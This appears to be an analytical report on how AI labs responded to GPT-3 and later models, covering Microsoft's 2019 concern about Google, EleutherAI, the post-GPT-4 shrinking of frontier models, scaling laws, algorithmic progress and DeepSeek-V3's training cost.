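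Google search interest in GPT-3 was highest in China. South Korea came second, at about a third of China's level, and the United States ranked 17th. These figures measure GPT-3's share of all Google searches in a country, and few people in China use Google, so China's figure may reflect a small and unusually technical group. But the ranking fits the release of the Chinese PanGu-α and the Korean HyperCLOVA in April and May 2021. In China, national policy may have mattered as much as any company's fear of OpenAI, because the government sponsors Peng Cheng Laboratory, which worked on PanGu-α and later supplied computing for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

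Publicity mattered for the richest labs because they already had nearly everything else they needed to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and computing power, but had lacked the insight that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with scale. He was very uncertain, though, whether the excitement of July 2020 had swayed particular decisions, because he couldn't separate its influence from that of the paper or of inside knowledge that reached other labs earlier. His best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publication, and news of it could have reached other labs in that time. If it did, DeepMind's lag was more than a year rather than seven months.

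### Microsoft's alarm about Google in 2019

There is one good record of a large company deciding to spend on AI because of a rival, but the rival was Google and the record predates GPT-3 by almost a year. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. The exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), became public on 30 April 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Fortune (2024) describes it as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI.

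Scott wrote that he had been dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain (another of Google's AI groups) were competing over game-playing programs. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. His example was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models.

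Scott could already see the effect on customers. Models like BERT had raised Google's score by 10 percentage points on one measure Microsoft used to compare how well search engines answered questions. He thought Gmail's sentence completion was getting "scarily good," and he judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and said it explained why he wanted to "do this." Redactions hide much of the email, but OODA Loop's *Microsoft Concern Over Google's Lead Drove OpenAI Investment* (2024) takes "this" to be the partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year the email was sent.

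Microsoft was under competitive pressure in the full sense. It was competing with a named rival for the same customers, and its executives said in private that they were spending because of that rival's lead. A technology chief who wants a larger budget has some reason to exaggerate the danger, but his colleagues could verify that Microsoft had failed to reproduce BERT quickly.

Scott's email is weaker evidence about the effect of model size. BERT-large had about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and Scott was worried about Google's ability to train models quickly and put them into products. The email also complicates the usual account of who was leading whom. Microsoft supplied the computing power for GPT-3. If fear of Google persuaded Microsoft to pay for it, GPT-3 was partly a response to a rival, and the competition that other labs may have felt after May 2020 had already begun.

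### Was anyone rushing to follow?

Some observers in 2020 were surprised that GPT-3 had not started a race. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an early reaction on an internet forum, put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Spending a billion dollars on a model scaled up a hundredfold would have taken 1% of that, and the writer thought it entirely plausible.

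Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, agreed that OpenAI's rivals had the money to build larger models but doubted that they would spend it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he argued that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race because the rivals lacked conviction. OpenAI's leaders believed the scaling hypothesis, which holds that simple neural networks become steadily more capable, and eventually generally intelligent, if developers keep making them larger and training them on more data. Branwen thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on such a speculative idea. He thought DeepMind expected to find the right algorithms one at a time and would scale up each one only after showing that it worked.

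His best evidence, noted on 26 October 2020, was that in the 152 days since GPT-3's publication no new model had come near it, or even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

DeepMind began to train Gopher the following month. It then waited a year to publish, as a later forum post, *Is the scaling race finally on?*, pointed out. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code and parameters to limit the spread of systems that could cause harm, and Cottier suspects the same motive for the delay. Branwen had therefore mistaken silence for inactivity at DeepMind, the fastest follower. Observers could make the same mistake about any lab that keeps its work secret, so publication dates are a poor guide to who was responding to whom.

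His argument was still partly right. It agrees with Cottier's finding that the large labs had the resources but did not believe in scale, and it fits Google's slower response. If every capable rival had felt strong pressure to match GPT-3, several could have done so within a year.

OpenAI seems to have been more worried about a race than its rivals were. It delayed publishing GPT-3 for some months, partly because it didn't want to speed up progress towards very powerful AI. A senior member of the company later recalled the wait as tense, since another lab might have published first and taken the credit, though no one has shown that any other lab was close.

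### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI dates its founding to July 2020, when interest in GPT-3 surged. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set it up as an online chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and give it away. No organisation more clearly intended to match GPT-3's size, but EleutherAI got only as far as GPT-NeoX-20B. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), Black, Biderman and colleagues said they believed it was the largest dense model of its kind that anyone could download.

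The group's members have given several reasons for stopping there. One is that a finished model of that size fits on a single processor. Another is that they couldn't get enough chips. Google had lent them some through a scheme for researchers, but too few to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company, then offered free use of its machines because it wanted them tested, but a worldwide shortage delayed the hardware for months. Black told Cottier that with more chips the group would have had a 40 to 50% chance of reproducing GPT-3, which Cottier thought optimistic.

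A third reason is that people left EleutherAI. Its retrospective on the period describes a long lull after February 2022, when its leaders took jobs elsewhere. Volunteers were learning skills that could earn them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, then working unpaid. Gao went to OpenAI. Leahy founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that, in the retrospective's half-joking description, would not let its employees share hazardous information. Someone with that concern might have doubted that releasing a still larger model to the public was a good idea.

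By the time EleutherAI had reorganised in late 2022, it no longer saw a need to train large models. It had built them so that researchers could study them, and researchers could now use larger ones that other groups had released to the public. The largest of these was as big as GPT-3, and EleutherAI's own GPT-NeoX-20B was in a three-way tie for sixth-largest public model. EleutherAI turned to research on how models work and trained a set of much smaller ones to study.

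The larger public models were what economists call strategic substitutes for EleutherAI's own, because each one reduced what the group would gain by building another. EleutherAI wanted large public models to exist and didn't mind who made them, so it stopped building its own. A company with customers to lose might have reacted to the same releases by scaling up.

### If GPT-3's maker had competed with nobody

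Most of the evidence from 2020 and 2021 would look much the same if a public institute with nothing to sell and no interest in prestige had built GPT-3, published the same paper and let the same people try the model. The examples of working code would have spread just as fast. DeepMind's managers would have had the same new reason to support a project already under way, and Google would have learned that it had been neglecting something valuable. Chinese and Korean developers would still have lacked a good model in their own languages.

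EleutherAI's and Meta's responses, however, would have depended on whether the institute gave GPT-3 away. It might have restricted access out of caution, as DeepMind did with Gopher, in which case both would have responded as they actually did.

The order in which labs responded also fits poorly with pressure from customers. Google had the most to lose if language models changed how people searched for information, while DeepMind had no large consumer business to protect. Yet DeepMind finished its model about 11 months before Google finished PaLM. Microsoft had little commercial need to beat GPT-3, since it was OpenAI's investor and partner, but it still worked with NVIDIA to train a model three times as large. The labs' different beliefs about scale explain this order better than how much business each had at risk. Rivalry for scientific credit is still a possible explanation, since DeepMind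 and OpenAI both wanted to lead the field, and neither timing nor publicity can distinguish it from labs simply being persuaded that scale worked.

Scott's email is the exception. It would make no sense without Google's search engine, and it is the kind of evidence of competitive pressure that a company's private correspondence can provide. No comparable document from DeepMind or Google about GPT-3 has become public.

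Branwen later came to think that the decisive shock was ChatGPT rather than GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written for GPT-3's second anniversary in 2022, he observed that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that Google Brain and DeepMind were prioritising scale. But he expected the large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use such models freely. In a later note he called this his most important wrong prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the large companies panicked. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and set them to work on a competitor. By Branwen's description, ChatGPT was only a somewhat improved version of an existing OpenAI model, made more convenient to use. Its popularity led Google to reorganise its research, even though it set no new record for size.

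## Why did frontier models become smaller after GPT-4?

Frontier models probably became smaller mainly because running a model for millions of users had become a large part of its cost, and because developers had found ways to improve models without adding parameters. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, and competition for users intensified. Yet outside estimates suggest that two of the leading models of late 2024 had between a tenth and a quarter of GPT-4's parameters. These estimates are evidence that rivals did not have to match each other's parameter counts.

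### Chinchilla against Gopher

One reason to match the size of a rival's model had weakened a year before GPT-4 came out. DeepMind had trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To test their new scaling law, Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
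|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, harder reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Its average MMLU score was above the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters, on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores.

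The comparison is imperfect. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and training on four times as much text makes it more likely that the training data included some of the test material. They therefore gave more weight to tests such as MMLU, where they thought this was less likely. They also had only these two large models to compare. But the differences in performance are big, and they match the team's predictions from more than 400 smaller models.

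Before Chinchilla, a lab could reasonably treat a rival's parameter count as a guide to the quality of its model. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times as large, but under Chinchilla's scaling law it should be only about 3.2 times as large. A lab with Gopher's compute that copied Gopher's size would now know it was building a worse model than Chinchilla that cost about four times as much to run.

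But the new law can't explain a lasting decline, because under it the best model size still increases with training compute. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a trillion parameters is the best size for a model trained with about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Switching to the law could have made models smaller once, but they should then have started growing again.

### Estimating the size of secret models

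OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer them. The best-known estimates come from Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Erdil compared how fast companies served their models with how much they charged.

| Model | Estimated parameters | Tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
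|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Not given | At most 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | About 200 billion | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 400 billion | About 60 | $15 |

A model's speed and price are clues to its size because it produces its answer one token at a time, and the processors must read its active parameters from memory for each one. A larger model is therefore slower unless the company spreads it over more chips, which costs more. Erdil used an Epoch AI model of this process, with an assumed price of $3 an hour for a suitable chip, to calculate the possible speeds and prices for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. To serve GPT-4o comfortably at over 100 tokens per second for $10, OpenAI probably needed a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

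Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, which would put GPT-4o anywhere between 100 and 400 billion parameters. He didn't know OpenAI's profit margin. GPT-4o could also be larger than estimated if it activates a smaller share of its parameters for each token, because that would make it faster at the same total size. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker still, because it rests mainly on Erdil's assumption that Anthropic made a good profit. A very efficient company might just have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at Anthropic's speed and price. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* describes even GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters only as a reported figure.

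These errors would have to be very large to hide the decline. GPT-4 had about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and if sizes had kept growing at that pace, the largest models would have reached nearly 8 trillion parameters by December 2024. Models with published sizes also suggest a decline. On an index that combines many tests, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion) both scored higher than the original GPT-4.

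*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size differently, by asking models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. A model can't work out the founding year of a little-known museum by reasoning, so it has to store the answer, and each parameter holds only about two to four bits of such knowledge. Li measured how scores rose with size across 93 models of known size, then used that relationship to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret. The method is even less precise than Erdil's, with a margin of error of about threefold in either direction, but it doesn't depend on prices or profit margins. Over successive generations, developers have fit more reasoning skill into each parameter, but Li found no sign that they have fit in more obscure facts, which suggests that smaller models gave up some of this knowledge.

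### Training a small model for longer

A model that nobody uses costs only what it took to train. Once it has users, the developer also pays for every token it reads or writes, and a smaller model is cheaper for each one. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the scaling law. If a model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and then serves T tokens to users, its lifetime compute is

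6ND + 2NT

The second term has a two instead of a six because a model in use doesn't need the extra work of adjusting its parameters.

In one of their examples, a model with 7 billion parameters needs more than twice as much training text as one with 13 billion to reach the same loss. The table shows the calculation for a developer who expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

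| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text (tokens) | 0.62 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
| Training compute (10^22 FLOP) | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Compute to serve 2 trillion tokens (10^22 FLOP) | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Lifetime compute (10^22 FLOP) | 10.0 | 8.4 |

The smaller model takes about 16% more compute to train than the larger one but about 16% less over its lifetime (Sardana and colleagues put the saving at 17%). Its total compute falls below the larger model's after about 650 billion served tokens. Popular models can serve billions of tokens a day, and at 5 billion a day the smaller model would reach that point in a little over four months.

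Choosing a smaller model can save a larger percentage of money than of compute. Processors may use only 1% of their capacity when a model generates text one token at a time, compared with about half in training. In one of Sardana and colleagues' cases, a 70-billion-parameter model that followed Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe would use 1.3% more compute over its lifetime than the most compute-efficient alternative, but would cost 36% more than the cheapest one.

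Longer training can replace only so many parameters. The next table uses the same constants to show what a smaller dense model needs in order to match one that has the best size for its training budget.

| Size compared with the larger model | Training text needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.4 times as much | 1.2 times as much |
| One quarter | 12 times as much | 2.9 times as much |
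| One eighth | About 1,000 times as much | About 125 times as much |

If a model is the best size for its training budget, one half as large can match it with little extra compute, but longer training alone can't make up for shrinking it to an eighth. So if GPT-4 was a dense model of the best size for its budget, OpenAI could not have got from GPT-4 to GPT-4o just by training for longer. If GPT-4 was too large for its budget, as Gopher was, a smaller model would have needed much less extra text to match it. Even then, better data and other new methods probably helped.

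Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models to see whether the approach works in practice. The models kept improving even at 10,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. But they improved more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicts, so the table probably understates the cost of making a model very small.

Meta increased its training compute without increasing model size. Llama 2 and Llama 3 each included a version with 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained the later one on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, which took about seven and a half times as much compute. A rival that looked only at parameter counts would have missed this increase.

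Erdil ranks the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 among the main causes of the decline in model size. A lab that competes for millions of users has to offer quick answers at a low price, and OpenAI charged a sixth as much per output token for GPT-4o as for GPT-4. Competition that might once have led a lab to build a larger model can therefore lead it to build a smaller one.

### Distillation, reasoning and synthetic data

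Developers also improved small models by distillation, training them on the outputs of a stronger model. A lab can train a very large model, use it to write high-quality examples, and sell only the small model that learned from them. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably done this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He was probably wrong about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as denying that the company used a larger or more expensive model to train it.

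A lab that relies on distillation still needs a large model, even if no customer ever uses it. The estimates based on speed and price cover only models on sale. So the released models could have become smaller while the largest models inside the labs kept growing, and outsiders would have had little way of knowing.

Test-time compute, the computation a model does when answering, gave labs another reason to prefer small models. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, it produces eleven times as much text. In the example above, the 7-billion-parameter model would then become cheaper after roughly 60 billion visible tokens instead of 650 billion. Speed also matters more, because a visible answer only needs to appear as fast as the user reads, while hidden reasoning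 keeps the user waiting until it finishes.

Labs were also using more compute to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Erdil compares this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned partly from games it played against itself. A lab can use extra compute to produce better text instead of training a larger model, so its total compute rises while the parameter count stays the same.

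Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the race for parameters resembled the old race among chip makers for higher clock speeds, which was a dead end. OpenAI had just stopped publishing its models' sizes, so he had a reason to play down the importance of size. But OpenAI later released smaller models.

### GPT-4.5, a giant that lasted months

OpenAI returned to larger models on 27 February 2025 with GPT-4.5. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it OpenAI's "largest and best model for chat yet." OpenAI wouldn't give its parameter count or training compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). An OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* called it "(probably) the largest model in the world." The company's chief system architect said that training it took more computing power than OpenAI had in any one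 cluster, in remarks reproduced in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.5, its most capable model yet*, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. Quartz reported that Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said OpenAI had run out of the processors it needed to offer the model to more subscribers at launch.

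To show what GPT-4.5's extra size achieved, the table compares OpenAI's own results for it with those for GPT-4o and o3-mini, a much smaller model that reasons before it answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
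| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o on every row, so a larger model still helped. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a 2025 analysis by tmychow, reached the same conclusion using Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta had released eight of them, of very different sizes, within eight months, which gave a rough measure of how much extra compute improves performance. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4 was at least as large as that measure predicted. But o3-mini easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming, where reasoning helps most. It lost heavily on obscure facts, which fits Li's argument that facts take up parameters.

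OpenAI had warned at launch that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers. On 14 April, less than seven weeks later, it announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer service. Its *Deprecations* page gives 14 July as the shutdown date and GPT-4.1 as the replacement. Engadget's *OpenAI is phasing out GPT-4.5 for developers* (2025) linked the decision to GPT-4.1's lower running costs. Subscribers could still use GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT at that point.

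A rival's smaller model may have hurt GPT-4.5 as much as GPT-4.5's own price did. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and regarded this as "a big disaster." This is an outsider's belief, but public scores also favoured Anthropic. Willison reports that GPT-4.5 scored 45% on one programming test, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 to 65%.

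### GPT-5 and the forecast of larger models

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5.

Frontier models became smaller after GPT-4 because OpenAI put its effort into post-training, in which developers train a model that has already learned from general text to reason and follow instructions. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new reasoning methods could cut the compute needed for general training by a factor of ten without making the model worse. For example, a lab that would have spent $200 million on general training and $2 million on post-training could get a similar model by spending $20 million and $2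 million.

That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that competition left OpenAI too little time to experiment on a very large model, since Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. If this is right, pressure from a rival made GPT-5's final training run smaller.

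A shortage of chips probably mattered too. Josh You estimated in Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025. To continue the pattern of earlier generations, GPT-5 would have needed a training run of about 10^27 FLOP, which he thought would take at least 200,000 processors and probably more. Such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months, and the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Its total spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

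In December 2024, Erdil estimated about an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 came out in that period and was very probably larger, but OpenAI soon withdrew it from developers. Outsiders can't check the forecast exactly because the sizes of Claude 4 and GPT-5 are secret. But in September 2025, Epoch AI itself wrote that labs had temporarily focused on relatively small models, and that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. So the forecast was probably wrong about most models, at least on timing.

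It may have been right about the direction. By April 2026, Li's test of factual knowledge suggested that several closed models were larger than the largest downloadable model, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. But Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* reports a finding by the consultancy Omdia that the largest models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021. Both can be true, since a fall followed by a recovery would leave little growth over the whole period. Erdil also gave a 60% chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the new generation appeared, and the very large models of 2026 will help test that forecast.

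### What rivals still had to match

In the years after GPT-4, competitors did not need to match the leader's parameter count. Anthropic overtook OpenAI at programming with a model that was probably smaller than GPT-4, and OpenAI withdrew its own largest model from developers within five months. The record-setting hypothesis already allowed for rivals winning with a new insight. Several such insights emerged after 2022, and most of them favoured smaller models.

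But rivals still had to match each other's capability. Epoch AI finds that models small enough to run on a personal computer catch up with the best models in less than a year, so a company that stopped improving its models would soon struggle to keep its customers. OpenAI's hurry to release GPT-5 is consistent with this competitive pressure, if Epoch AI is right about the company's motives.

Pressure to match a rival's capability leads labs to build larger models when that is the cheapest way to improve. In 2020 the published advice was to add parameters. In 2024 a lab could often get more from longer training or better reasoning, and a follower could also save money by learning from the leader's model. If those methods become more expensive or less effective, the same competition could push model sizes up again. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again in a similar way, because post-training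 was growing so fast that it would soon cost as much as the rest of training.

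## Can a rival compete without matching the leader's scale?

A rival can match the leader's current capability with much less compute than the leader used, if it accepts a delay of some months. Chips get cheaper, training methods improve, and a follower can learn from the leader's model. But the leader gains from most of the same improvements. A follower that wants to stay only a few months behind must keep enlarging its own training runs, so the leader's growth still puts some pressure on it.

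### What it cost to repeat GPT-3

Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million), and that OPT-175B's cost Meta $1.7 million two years later. Including experiments and failed attempts, he estimated totals of $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Meta used more training compute than OpenAI, so most of the saving came from its newer chips, which cost about as much to rent as OpenAI's.

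Money could also make up for inexperience. In Cottier's simple model, a project's compute budget is

budget = P × K × D / U

A project's compute budget is P × K × D / U. P is the list price of the final training run on chips working at full speed, K is the project's total compute divided by the final run's, D is the share of the list price that the team pays, and U is the share of the chips' full speed that it achieves. For GPT-3's training compute, P was about $0.82 million in 2022. A top lab with its own machines might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, for a budget of about $1 million. Cottier thought four people with two years of combined experience might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, for a budget of $8.6 million.

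A follower could save again by not copying GPT-3's size. Cottier used the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the constants they had fitted:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens. He lowered the compute budget step by step, choosing the best split between parameters and tokens each time, until the predicted loss rose to GPT-3's.

| | GPT-3 | Cheapest equivalent |
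|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 1.17 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.061 | 0.141 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.172 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Training compute (10^23 FLOP) | 3.15 | 1.05 |

The smaller model needs only a third of the compute. At the best split between model size and training text, increasing either by 1% would help equally, so 0.34 times the size penalty equals 0.28 times the data penalty. For GPT-3, the first product is 0.021 and the second is 0.070, so OpenAI would have gained over three times as much from adding text as from increasing the model's size by the same percentage. Cottier estimated that the smaller model's training run would cost about $0.3 million on a developer's own chips, or $1 million on rented ones.

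How much compute a rival saves depends on the constants in the formula. With those in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the model that matches GPT-3's loss with the least compute has about 40 billion parameters and uses 60% of GPT-3's compute. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Cottier estimates that EleutherAI used nearly 10^23 FLOP on GPT-NeoX-20B. Under the formula, that should have brought the model almost level with GPT-3, but it was clearly weaker. Amazon's AlexaTM 20B, however, roughly followed the recipe that needs less compute and beat GPT-3 on some tests.

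### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers call such savings algorithmic progress and measure it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Two estimates from December 2025 put this factor well above the older figure of about three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and related the scores to training compute. Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of a series of scores on another index.

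| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's earlier study (2024), general training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, median across scores | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher, weighted average across scores | about 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 |

Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an interval from 2 to 50. Lower figures are still common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources whose figures imply that the required compute halves every six to eight months.

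For a follower, the rate determines how much it saves by waiting.

| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 69% | 33% | 11% |
| 10-fold | 46% | 10% | 1% |
| 20-fold | 37% | 5% | 0.25% |

Even at the fastest of these rates, a lab that wants to trail the leader by only four months needs over a third of the leader's compute, unless it has some advantage of its own.

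### Why the estimates differ so widely

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little compute anyone needs to reach a level that some model has already reached. A follower may train on examples written by the leader's model, and it knows from the start that the goal is possible. Frontier progress, meaning how much further the best lab could go with the same compute, may be slower. Catch-up is more relevant to a question about rivals.

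The data are also thin. Labs keep the compute of many leading models secret, so Scher often had to fit a line through fewer than eight models, and one unusual model can change the slope drastically. The line for one score begins with xAI's Grok 3. A week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute. Training methods don't improve that much in a week, so the gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got. A reader objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were driving the whole estimate. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. That answers the objection, but the median still looks more reliable than the average.

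Ho and colleagues had a similar problem in their main method. They modelled capability as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a lab's methods and data. Once k is known, any rise in capability that compute doesn't explain counts as progress in b. But according to Scher, they estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. If k is too low, the method credits too much of the improvement to better methods. Some statistical estimates also assume that every lab's methods are equally good at any given time. Epoch AI notes an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this could have made one of them up to nine times too high.

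Test scores are also hard to compare. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, and part of a newer model's score often comes from test-time compute, which estimates based on training compute leave out.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a direct measure of the lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its analysts took the leading open model on each day and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better. They counted the open model as level with a closed one if it won in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores, a lenient test. When they required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

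Open models lag further behind on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may be training, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. Part of the difference could also come from outside companies that host open models badly, since testers often use those companies to keep their questions private. On cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

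These open models also used much less training compute than the closed models they caught up with. The figures below are from Epoch AI, whose capability index uses the same method as Ho and colleagues' scale.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
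| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, passed GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute, but 21 months later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months with roughly an eleventh of the compute. That is a far larger reduction than the delay alone should have allowed, so either the estimate of GPT-5's compute is much too high or Moonshot had other advantages.

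Moonshot competed without matching OpenAI's estimated training compute, but it still built a far larger model than GPT-3. Its Kimi K2.5 was a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters in total.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published a price for V3 that became famous. An article on a Chinese technology site, Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), repeats the calculation. Training took 2.788 million hours on NVIDIA's H800 processors, and at an assumed rent of $2 an hour this comes to

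2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

This is less than half of what Cottier thinks OpenAI paid for GPT-3's final run, for about ten times as much compute.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the processor time for training the model. It excludes salaries, data, the earlier experiments that led to the design, and the capital needed to own a cluster. Cottier assumed that a whole project uses about three times the compute of its final run, with a range of two to five. If that held for DeepSeek, compute for the project would have cost about $17 million, with a range of $11 million to $28 million. A rival that expected to compete for $5.6 million would have badly underestimated the cost, but even $28 million is a small sum for a company the size of Google or Meta.

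According to Huxiu, V3 made the industry ask whether leading models really needed ever more processors. At least one rival kept scaling. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI very tentatively estimates used about 150 times V3's training compute. A rich lab can use a cheaper method to get the same result for less money or a better result for the same money.

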